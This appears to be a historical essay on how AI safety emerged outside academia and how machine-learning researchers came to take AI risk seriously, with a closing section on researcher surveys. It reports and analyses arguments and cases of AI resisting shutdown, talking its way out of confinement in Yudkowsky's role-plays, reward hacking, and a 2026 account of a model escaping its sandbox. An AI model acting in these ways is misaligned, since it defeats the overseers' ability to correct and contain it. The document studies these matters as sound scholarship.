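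In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to test Vinge's point about confinement. He played a confined AI and argued by text with a volunteer who could keep it locked up. The volunteer let it out, and so did a second one a few months later. These few role-plays are weak evidence about machines and could convince hardly anyone who wasn't there, because the volunteers came from his own mailing lists and he kept the transcripts private. An academic supervisor would have insisted on a better design, or might have told him to work on something else. Yudkowsky came to regard most of what he had written before 2002 as obsolete.

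### Philosophers, donors and a forum

Nick Bostrom took a slower, academic route. He was worried about AI as a doctoral student, but he could not set up the Future of Humanity Institute until 2005, when he had a post at Oxford. Philosophy suited the subject at the time, because philosophers can publish thought experiments without building anything. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it would prevent anyone from switching it off, because being switched off would mean fewer paperclips.

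Giving the machine a limited goal doesn't obviously help. A machine that has to make exactly a million paperclips and then stop can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it may keep recounting and use ever more resources. Wiener had already warned that machines might carry out instructions too literally. Bostrom added that such a machine would have a reason to resist correction.

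Steve Omohundro made this argument general in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He had been a computer science professor at the University of Illinois and by then ran a small company, so he knew the field well but no longer depended on it for a job. He argued that almost any goal gives a machine the same few subsidiary goals. Suppose a machine will achieve its goal with probability *p* if it keeps running and with probability zero if someone switches it off. Then, whatever the goal is, the machine does better by staying on if *p* is above zero and resisting takes little effort. Similar reasoning applies to acquiring resources, improving itself and keeping its goal unchanged. The argument assumes that the machine acts consistently to achieve its goal. Burden et al. object that people are intelligent without behaving that way, so an advanced AI might not behave that way either.

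Someone could have written Omohundro's paper in the 1960s, because it relied only on Good's idea and the theory of rational choice that von Neumann and Morgenstern had published in 1944. It did not require powerful computers or deep learning. This counts against the view that nobody could have improved on the early speculation without better technology. But the paper would not have satisfied a researcher who wanted to run an experiment, because no machine in 2008 was capable enough to show the behaviour it described.

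Most of the discussion took place online. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote for it. At the end of 2008 the two used the blog to debate how suddenly AI might overtake people. In 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts to start the forum LessWrong, which the Singularity Institute described as a key place for finding recruits. The institute's visiting fellows had often discovered it through the forum. Like a university department, the forum gave newcomers shared reading and people to argue with.

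The institute's money came from a few individuals, chiefly the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype. It had to persuade only one or two rich people, rather than the committee of established researchers an academic would have had to satisfy. The sums were small by later standards. The institute's Canadian branch gave a $10,000 prize to Shane Legg, an AI researcher who went on to co-found the company DeepMind in 2010. In 2011 the institute's Berkeley staff were still working out of four apartments.

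### The AI profession considers the question

In 2008 the AI profession had a good opportunity to take over the subject. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then AAAI's president, commissioned a study of long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman. The study panel's terms of reference mentioned Good and Vinge and included responding to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines. The panel had twenty-five members in all, including Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun and Andrew Ng, but nobody from Yudkowsky's institute or Bostrom's. After months of discussion by email and phone, nineteen members met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009.

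The panel is useful evidence about the drawbacks of switching fields, because its members largely avoided them. They were well-known researchers who could continue their own work and only had to recommend that someone study the problem.

In their interim report of August 2009, Horvitz and Selman wrote that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. But members agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to avoid unexpected results. Some also wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish its possible forms, which would help people judge how likely it was. These proposals from inside the field were a reasonable first research agenda for AI safety.

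But the group that dealt with these questions also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to more immediate practical problems. It suggested this before anyone had done the technical work that some members thought would clarify the likelihood. People can consistently think something improbable and still want a better estimate, but the interim report gives little argument for the low probability. The chairs' main evidence was that AI had progressed gracefully and, in the view of many AI scientists, disappointingly slowly. They used it to explain why their meeting differed from the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where biologists urgently needed to decide what to do about new ways of altering genes.

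The panel was readier to anticipate some other dangers. It thought that criminals or hostile governments might one day use AI to make malicious software that learns about its victims. The chairs knew of no case of this, yet the panel favoured research on defences in advance of any evidence. Its members may have found criminal misuse more plausible, but existing specialists in computer security and intrusion detection could also start work on it, and Kuhn would have expected researchers to prefer it for that reason. The panel's second group seems to have moved in the same direction. AAAI's web page gives its subject as the nature and timing of potentially disruptive advances, while the interim report describes a group on shorter-term challenges.

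Little came of the suggestion to study intelligence explosions. The final report had not appeared by August 2009, and three years later a book on the singularity reprinted the interim text as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*. The effort to reassure people also had mixed results. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists press coverage that includes a *New York Times* article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

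The panel's main legacy was further study. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) announced a hundred-year project at Stanford University that would report on AI's effects every five years. Loss of control was one of eighteen suggested topics. Horvitz asked what research would help people understand a possible intelligence explosion, a question some panel members had already wanted answered in 2009. He also wrote that anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted. GeekWire summarised the first report, published in 2016, as a reason to put away nightmares of a robot uprising for at least fifteen years.

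At least seven members of the 2008–2009 panel also served on the panel whose report AAAI (2025) published, this time alongside Stuart Russell. They had evidently not found the long-term future of AI too disreputable to discuss. But the first panel never produced a group of people whose job was to work on the problem.

### Why students and not professors?

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who took part in the early online discussions, has asked why founding the field fell to "a bunch of kids/students". He is puzzled that nobody with credentials and connections did so first, particularly after Vinge's essay. As far as Dai knows, Vinge never joined the mailing lists or contacted anyone in AI safety.

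Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied that he wasn't surprised. In his view, young people and outsiders usually pioneer new fields. Older people have more expertise and resources, but he thinks it matters more that existing paradigms have shaped their thinking and that they have much more to lose. He added that the seven years between Vinge's essay and the founding of the institute were not such a long gap. Dai answered that established researchers had founded every field he could think of, such as cryptography, though he conceded that those fields were narrower and more mathematical than AI safety.

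Ngo's answer combines a claim about paradigms with a claim about having more to lose, and the early documents fit neither very well. Wiener, Good and Vinge had established careers and published their warnings anyway, and the AAAI panel's members didn't have much to lose by recommending research. The claim about paradigms fits better if it is about what researchers think they can work on rather than what they can imagine. The panel understood the idea of an intelligence explosion well enough, but steered attention toward problems its members already knew how to approach. The claim about having more to lose is hard to test from published papers, because people rarely write that they avoided a topic to protect their careers.

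Dai's own story points to a reason that Ngo left out, the belief that others were already working on the problem. As a first-year college student in 1994, Dai read one of Vinge's novels and began to worry about an AI takeover. He had no paradigm or career to protect, but he went into cryptography because he assumed that plenty of smarter people would be working on AI takeover. In a reply printed with the panel's report in 2012, one writer similarly expected more and more people to join the effort over time, and wrote that "No one need cry in the wilderness for help on this".

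Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that *n* people would each gain *v* if somebody did a job, and that anyone who did it would have to give up *c*, which is less than *v*. If they all follow the same strategy and can't coordinate, each of them will hold back with probability (*c*/*v*)^(1/(*n* − 1)), and the chance that nobody does the job is (*c*/*v*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). That chance rises with the number of people. When *c* is a quarter of *v*, it is about 6% with two people and 21% with ten. The model doesn't apply to researchers who thought there was no job to do, who were probably the majority. But it may explain why the few who were worried, including some with credentials, did so little.

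### What the documents favour

Of the four explanations, the one best supported by the record before 2012 is that the early arguments were too speculative to sustain a research programme. The people who gave the warnings said they were speculating, and the AAAI panel rejected the main conclusion even though the panel had little to lose by accepting it. This explains why few researchers took up the subject, but not fully why nobody in a profession of thousands was assigned to it, even after some of the profession's leading members had named the first questions to study.

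Some evidence also supports the exclusion explanation. Interim reports and popular books treated the worry as belonging to futurists and novelists. Burden et al. report that Martin Rees, an eminent astronomer who was himself writing about threats to humanity, placed Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe". But AAAI held a symposium on machine ethics in 2005, and in 2009 Russell and Peter Norvig mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky in the new edition of their textbook. By then, someone could probably have raised the subject politely inside AI. A rejected paper or a refused grant from those years would strengthen the case for exclusion, but these documents contain neither.

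Chance clearly affected who founded the first organisation and when. If the Atkinses had not donated, or if Yudkowsky had not changed his mind about the danger, there might have been no safety institute in 2000. It is less clear that chance kept AI researchers from being first. Bostrom reached the subject through philosophy. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risk at length in a 2004 book, apparently without relying on either Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Without the Singularity Institute, the first lasting organisation would probably have been Bostrom's at Oxford, five years later, and its founder would still have come from outside AI.

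## The historical record of entry into machine learning, 2013 to 2026

At the end of 2012, AI safety had two small institutes, an online forum and hardly any machine-learning researchers. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton's team at the University of Toronto won the main image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a deep neural network, and within a few years most AI research used deep learning. Machine-learning researchers therefore first heard the arguments about risk while their systems were improving unusually fast, which makes it hard to say whether the arguments or the progress persuaded them to take the risk seriously.

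### Russell and Bostrom

Stuart Russell, whose textbook a generation of AI students had used, raised the worry on a panel at a major AI conference in 2013. In April 2014 he wrote a newspaper article about it with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

Later that year Russell explained the problem in terms of optimisation, which is what most machine-learning programs do. Suppose a program sets *n* variables to maximise a score, and the score depends on only *k* of them. The program can set the other *n* − *k* to anything that helps, and will often push them to extremes. Someone who tells a self-driving car only to minimise journey time leaves the passengers' comfort and other people's lives out of the score. AI researchers could check this against their own experience without believing in an intelligence explosion.

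Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, after Russell had begun speaking. Burden et al. summarize the argument for AI risk at that time as resting on two premises. The first is that AI will improve in a sudden jump, until one goal-directed system can dominate the world. The second is that almost any goal would lead such a system to catastrophe, for the reasons Omohundro gave. The conclusion is that building one will end in disaster unless the designers are very careful. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book. By December, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), the book and remarks by Musk and Hawking were getting a lot of media attention.

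A few AI researchers, such as Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, published critical responses. Some of the most careful criticism came later, from people who worked on AI safety. Paul Christiano argued that slightly worse versions usually precede a new technology, which makes a sudden jump unlikely. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's own institute, doubted the second premise. He pointed out that most possible aeroplanes have some of their windows open, but nobody expects to fly in one, because designers don't choose at random. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he said he no longer found the book's central argument convincing. Burden et al. think the case remains plausible, partly because gradual progress could also end badly. An AI researcher in 2014 could therefore have had good reasons to doubt the book, but sympathetic people needed several years of paid work to set some of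 them out.

### The letter and the grants

Tegmark had helped found the Future of Life Institute, which held a conference in Puerto Rico on the first weekend of 2015. The organisers circulated a four-paragraph open letter calling for research on how to get the benefits of AI and avoid its "pitfalls". Tegmark wanted wording acceptable both to people who feared superintelligence and to people who thought the press was maligning their field. Oren Etzioni, who was in the second group, signed. About 150 people signed at first, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives a total of 8,600 by the following year. Because the wording was so mild, the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many signatories were worried.

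A twelve-page agenda came with the letter. Russell and his co-authors asked how engineers can show that a system meets its specification, that the specification is what people want, and that attackers can't interfere with the system. They also raised the old worry in engineering terms by asking how people could regain control if all this failed.

Elon Musk's $10 million donation funded grants that researchers could apply for, and in July 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million to 37 teams. One grant supported Paul Christiano while he worked on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which probably did more than any other paper to establish AI safety as a subject in machine learning.

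### A student's memory of Montreal

David Krueger started a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, in one of the few groups that then specialised in deep learning. He had entered the field largely because he feared human extinction. In his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, he recalls expecting that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about it. He found that most hadn't thought about it. When he told some labmates over drinks that superhuman AI would "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were crazy.

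This is one participant's memory from more than a decade later, and he isn't neutral. He now runs a non-profit called Evitable, and on the podcast For Humanity he discussed it and his view that people have less than five years to change course. He also first wrote that Russell began speaking out after Bostrom's book appeared, then corrected this in the next instalment.

An early 2015 email that Krueger reproduces is better evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, had sent the group a radio interview in which he played down the risk, and an article criticising the open letter. Krueger replied that the agenda conveyed too little urgency, probably on purpose, to win wider support. The thread grew to 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. Krueger remembers Bengio arguing around that time that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.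 Krueger thinks researchers engaged with the topic only because the publicity had made them feel they had to defend themselves. Under Gieryn's account of boundary work, that is when we would expect them to respond.

Krueger had hoped that Russell's support would settle whether serious people worried about AI risk. Instead, he says, colleagues wrote Russell off as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the older approaches that machine learning had overtaken. Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, so they could dismiss him only as an outsider to the part of the field they thought mattered. His argument was about objectives, which neural networks also have, though his colleagues may have sincerely doubted that he understood neural networks.

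By about 2016 the mockery had mostly given way to politeness. Krueger would tell a stranger at a conference that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and the stranger would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. He found this bizarre, though specialists treat each other's fields the same way. Dario Amodei, first author of "Concrete Problems", said in an interview published as *Transcript* (Conn, 2016) that he was happy for a large part of the field to leave safety to others as long as enough people worked on it, though he thought too few had done so a year earlier.

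### Reward hacking and the cleaning robot

Amodei became interested in AI safety through ordinary failures. At Baidu and Google he had seen speech recognisers that worked well on clear American voices but failed on accents or background noise. Google's photo software had labelled black people as gorillas. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted problems he could test on existing systems.

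Bostrom had imagined a superintelligent machine that achieves its stated goal in a way nobody wanted. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," by Amodei and others, studied the same gap between stated and intended goals without assuming superintelligence. One of the problems it described was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by a trick that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any mess might close its eyes instead of cleaning.

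Suppose the robot loses one point per minute for every mess in view. It starts with ten messes and can clean one a minute. If it does the job properly, it loses 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 points. If it switches off its camera at once, it loses none. A learning algorithm that tries both will learn to switch off the camera, without any malice or understanding. Capping the reward doesn't help, because the robot can still get the maximum by seeing nothing.

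A graduate student could work on this by putting a simulated robot in a room with a device that distorts what it sees, then counting how often each training method leads it to use the device. The original worry is still in the paper, though it is easy to miss. Amodei and colleagues note that if a person supplies the reward, the system may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

Olah (2016), a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most earlier discussion had been very hypothetical and speculative. He described the paper's five problems as minor at the time but important for future systems. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) called them very practical. Etzioni, a critic of earlier arguments about AI risk, told a journalist, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought that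 such critics had mainly objected to vagueness, and that the paper was well received because it gave researchers something to write papers about.

A test suite, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), followed within eighteen months. Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built small simulated worlds in which the program sees one score while the experimenters judge it by another, hidden score. Comparing the two scores shows whether the program did what the experimenters wanted. Kuhn would have expected such puzzles to attract researchers.

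But Etzioni, an insider, had already offered the field a puzzle of this kind. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld published "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" at the AAAI conference. They asked colleagues to formalise Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm people, and they concentrated on programs that make plans. No field followed, although the paper was by computer scientists and appeared at a leading conference a year after Vinge's essay. This was probably because the planning programs of 1994 could do little damage. Amodei and colleagues similarly suggest that side effects and reward hacking had received little study because they matter more for complex agents in complex surroundings. If they are right, researchers needed machines that had the problem as well as a clear definition of it.

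The paper also owed more to the outsiders than its tone implies. It put Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes under the heading "Futurist Community" and called some of the work at Yudkowsky's more philosophical. But it also credited Yudkowsky's institute with studying several of the same problems, thanked people from both circles for comments, and received funding from the Future of Life Institute. As with phrenology, insiders took up some of the outsiders' ideas while keeping some distance from the outsiders themselves.

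### What the translation left out

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real failures. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had a way to monitor its drivers but managers rarely used it, so the lack of supervision was not only a technical problem. US investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In an earlier fatal crash, a Tesla driver could have overridden the car but relied on it too much to be ready.

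Raji and Dobbe also object that Amodei and colleagues define an accident by what the designer intended. By that definition, if a company knowingly builds a system that harms somebody else, the harm isn't an accident. Amodei and colleagues had set such harms aside as separate topics that deserved work. Raji and Dobbe's criticism about management seems harder to answer, because a laboratory could solve all five problems and still ignore its own alarms. Disagreement over whose harms count contributed to a split between AI safety and AI ethics, which also shows in the papers each side publishes.

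Krueger makes the opposite complaint in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, which describes the adoption of the term "AI safety" around 2015 as an attempt to make work on extinction respectable by grouping it with problems such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. He later became a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, where his fellow research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. The broader term had attracted people without persuading them to share the original concern about extinction.

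### Berkeley and the off switch

Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016, with professors from several universities, including Bart Selman of the earlier AAAI study. Most of the early money came from outside the university. Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.6 million over five years. This funder was close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Berkeley, an old university, had added a new unit without changing how its other departments worked, much as Hannan and Freeman would expect.

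The centre soon had an answer to Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues imagined a robot that doesn't know the value *U* its owner would place on an action. If the robot acts, it expects *E*[*U*], and if it switches itself off, it gets zero. If it waits and lets the owner decide, the owner permits the action only when *U* is positive, so the robot expects *E*[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than the other two. If *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working.

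The result depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is sure of *U* gains nothing by waiting, and a robot whose owner often makes mistakes may do better by ignoring them. Nate Soares and colleagues, some of them from Yudkowsky's institute, had already shown the problems that arise if a designer simply assigns a value to being switched off. Burden et al. explain that a machine will resist being switched off if the value is too low and provoke people into pressing the button if it is too high. If the designer balances the two exactly, the machine has an incentive to take large risks. By 2016 a Berkeley professor and Yudkowsky, who was self-taught, were working on versions of the same technical problem.

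### Ng, Etzioni and LeCun

Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists established researchers who took the risk seriously, such as David McAllester, who thought it inevitable that machines would one day design better machines. But the best-known replies from inside the field were dismissive, for different reasons.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu and a former member of the AAAI panel, said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "overpopulation on the planet Mars". The comparison implies that the danger is remote and that nobody can usefully work on it yet. Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that AI research was more like a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

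The first half of Ng's comparison looks much weaker now that AI systems write software and prove new theorems. The record on the second half is mixed. Some useful work was possible well before the danger was close. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others trained a simulated robot by asking people which of two short clips of its behaviour they preferred. The aim was to let people supervise a machine without having to specify their goals exactly, and companies later used the method to turn language models into helpful assistants. The more abstract mathematics that Yudkowsky's institute produced in those years has had little visible use in today's systems.

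In 2016 Etzioni polled fellows of AAAI and reported that most put superintelligence more than twenty-five years away or ruled it out. The headline was that experts didn't think it a threat. Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They said Bostrom's book had made an impression because it explained how success in AI could go wrong, and that Etzioni hadn't addressed this. That explanation doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, they also found Etzioni's results similar to those of an earlier survey that Bostrom had used. Etzioni responded constructively and apologised.

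Etzioni later named his warning signs, which *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and limited versions of the Turing test, such as working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Language models have since mastered the pronoun puzzles, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, though the taxis still have trouble with unusual situations. *New article from Oren Etzioni* adds that anyone who builds a working driverless car or AI doctor must already have solved some limited safety problems. Those solutions may not work for more capable systems.

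Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argued in a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador that people want to dominate each other because evolution shaped them that way, and that intelligence alone would not give a machine that drive. This argument doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives. Russell replied that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, which is a short version of Omohundro's argument.

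Experiments have since given Russell some support. Krueger noted in a 2026 forum discussion that AI systems in experiments had tried many times to copy themselves out of the computers they ran on. He was discussing an OpenAI model that had escaped from its sandbox, a closed test environment, and complained that the company hadn't noticed for days. But experimenters have often set up the conflict that leads to this behaviour, and an escape during one task is not evidence of a lasting wish for power.

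Part of the sceptics' case has held up better. Early writers often imagined a machine that causes disaster by following its instructions literally. Garfinkel argued that understanding what people mean is part of being capable, so ability and good behaviour may be harder to separate than those writers supposed. Language models usually interpret vague requests sensibly, though a model can understand a request and still take a shortcut to the reward.

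In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) drew parallels between doubts about AI risk and other kinds of scientific scepticism, and looked for ways to reduce those doubts. The comparison was unfair to many doubters. People who deny an established finding reject a large body of evidence, but in 2021 the case for extinction risk still consisted mostly of arguments and small demonstrations.

### What capable models changed

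In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs, because it feared misuse. It invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss the implications. Nicholas Carlini attended for Google, intending to argue that the caution was unreasonable. He now says in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that he was right for the wrong reasons. In his view, GPT-2 did no harm because it was not capable enough to do any, and the people who worried about later versions had the better argument. In an October 2025 keynote, which he later published as *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), he asked a conference of language-model researchers whether their work was worth its risks.

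Hinton changed his mind more publicly, leaving Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought machines more intelligent than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, but no longer did. He cited the performance of recent models, and also argued that digital systems have an advantage over brains because thousands of copies of a model can learn different things and share them at once, while people have to explain what they know to each other slowly.

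Krueger recalls that by around 2016 Bengio had stopped treating the concern as nonsense and considered it valid for a few people to study, though less pressing than other problems. In 2023, after trying ChatGPT, Bengio cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between five and twenty years. He later said that a psychological effect had probably kept him and Hinton from thinking about the risk sooner, a rare admission from an insider.

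On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger says he initiated it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but LeCun and Ng did not. According to *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023), the White House press secretary could not suppress a laugh earlier that spring at a question about everyone dying. *AI #14* reported approvingly that no one laughed when a reporter raised the subject after the statement.

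Readers sometimes misunderstood what a signature meant. Two days after the statement, Schneier explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he worried about AI and robots because they act on the physical world and because one flaw can affect every copy of a system. He added that he should learn not to sign group statements. The signatures also weren't independent, since some people presumably signed because Hinton and Bengio had.

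### Argument, status or machines

Arguments alone were not enough to move the field, since it should otherwise have moved in 2008, when Omohundro published, or by 2014 at the latest. They did affect people who engaged with them at length, such as Bengio, but they seem to have made the topic acceptable rather than urgent. The effect of Russell's standing is hard to separate from that of the arguments, because he was repeating them. His standing brought in other professors and helped attract grants, but it had little effect in Montreal, where deep-learning researchers didn't accept him as an authority on their methods.

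Capable language models appear to have had the largest effect on what senior researchers believed. Many sceptics had granted that superintelligence might be dangerous but objected that it was far away, so a sudden advance gave them a reason to reconsider, as Hinton and Bengio did. LeCun had also objected to the idea that intelligence brings a drive to dominate, and he thought language models were the wrong route to human-level AI. Their progress did not change his mind on either point, and in 2024 he said that researchers still lacked even a hint of a design for a system "smarter than a house cat". Ng is harder to explain in this way, because his stated objection had been distance, yet in 2023 he kept his conclusion and argued that large companies were promoting fears of extinction to obtain regulation that would hurt their competitors.

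The record therefore partly supports Polanyi's defence of orthodoxy. Some leading doubters changed their minds when the evidence changed, and Hinton gave up a senior post at Google to say so. But they were responding mainly to evidence that the machines were powerful, since in 2023 there was still little evidence that powerful machines would escape control. The timing also suited the companies, which by then had their own reasons to appear responsible.

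Frickel and Gross's account fits the order of events in machine learning better than it fits the founding. A senior insider complained in public in 2013, and organised research grew after 2015. Krueger and a few other students had arrived earlier, but they worked almost alone until the letter, the grants and "Concrete Problems" appeared. However, younger researchers at companies and universities wrote "Concrete Problems", and Amodei attributed his interest to failures he had seen at work rather than to Russell. Younger people did much of the research, but senior people seem to have made it easier to pursue.

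By late 2026, few people in machine learning would find a talk on AI risk at a leading conference strange. The older safety institutions have partly moved away from research. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) reports that Soares, who leads Yudkowsky's institute, said he was much more focused on raising awareness than on research. Many other safety researchers still publish outside the usual channels. The rapid progress that persuaded mainstream researchers to take AI risk seriously has given some safety researchers a new reason to do so. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend the time writing papers.

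## Surveys and interviews with AI researchers

AI researchers who stayed away from AI safety may never have come across the arguments for it, may have found them weak, or may have accepted them and kept working on something else. Clearer explanations would help in the first case and stronger evidence in the second. The third calls for money, jobs or problems that people can make progress on.

The main series of surveys on this topic began only in 2016, so its results are mainly evidence about how AI safety grew and only indirect evidence about how it started. The closest thing to an earlier survey is the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009, but its members were not a representative sample of AI researchers.

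### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has led the series. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. The team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. They also asked randomly chosen groups similar questions in different words, which shows how much the answers depend on the wording.

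| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run result, such as human extinction, assuming that machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |
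| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19% |

Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in general, because the first is one case of the second. Yet respondents' median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI in general, and the same inconsistency appeared in 2022. The means differ by about three percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance with groups of this size. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. The figures are therefore rough, and it seems safest to conclude only that a typical respondent did not consider the risk negligible.

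The researchers' risk estimates could be far too high. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was put. The graduates gave much lower figures after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought more about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that 5% is a considered estimate.

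*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in language processing without asking for probabilities. It analysed 327 replies from people with at least two recent papers at the field's main conferences, about 5% of those who qualified. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed said they would have accepted a less extreme comparison. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all. The sample leaned toward Americans and Twitter users, and the survey closed in June 2022, before ChatGPT.

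Answers to an open-ended question give a very different impression. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe a survey of more than 4,000 researchers, which they believe is the largest so far. They wanted to know whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices represented researchers' opinions. The answers date from the summer of 2024, so they don't reflect the more than two years of rapid progress since then.

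Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports how 3,718 people answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" About 3% named existential risk and another 4% alignment or control. Malicious use, careless misuse and misinformation each drew between 9% and 11%. Karanam calls these results a clear corrective to media hype about extinction.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Someone can put the probability of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Grace and colleagues also found in their 2023 survey that 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. But a person's greatest worry may predict what they will work on better than their estimate of the probability of extinction does.

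### Who answers

Critics have faulted the AI Impacts surveys for their premises and funding as well as their wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tom Dietterich, who in 2016 had asked Bostrom for testable experiments. He declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions, partly because some told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions mentioned extinction without specifying how it would happen. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders close to effective altruism.

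Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she generally doesn't answer strangers' emails asking for more work. She suspected, probably correctly, that the people who do answer are more junior. When Grace and colleagues looked up samples of people who had and hadn't responded, they found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, and people in industry were 61% as likely. The survey therefore underrepresents senior researchers and company staff, who are best placed to redirect the field.

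People already worried about extinction are less likely to have produced the result. The invitation described the survey only as being about the future of AI progress, and it offered $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and, as AI Impacts points out, respondents who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence against bias, but it also means that many respondents were guessing about something they had hardly considered, which supports Dietterich's complaint that few of them had carefully analysed the risk.

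Low response rates are a problem for all these surveys. AI Impacts puts the response rate for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at 4%, and notes that the survey's organisers don't appear to have reported checking whether respondents were typical.

To explain why so few insiders worked on safety, though, the number of worried researchers matters more than their share. In 2023, 38% of respondents, or about 1,000 people, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, those 1,000 would be 5% to 6% of the researchers it reached. A new research area can start with a few dozen people, so disbelief did not keep the number of insiders working on safety small, at least by 2023.

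### Unfamiliar or unconvinced?

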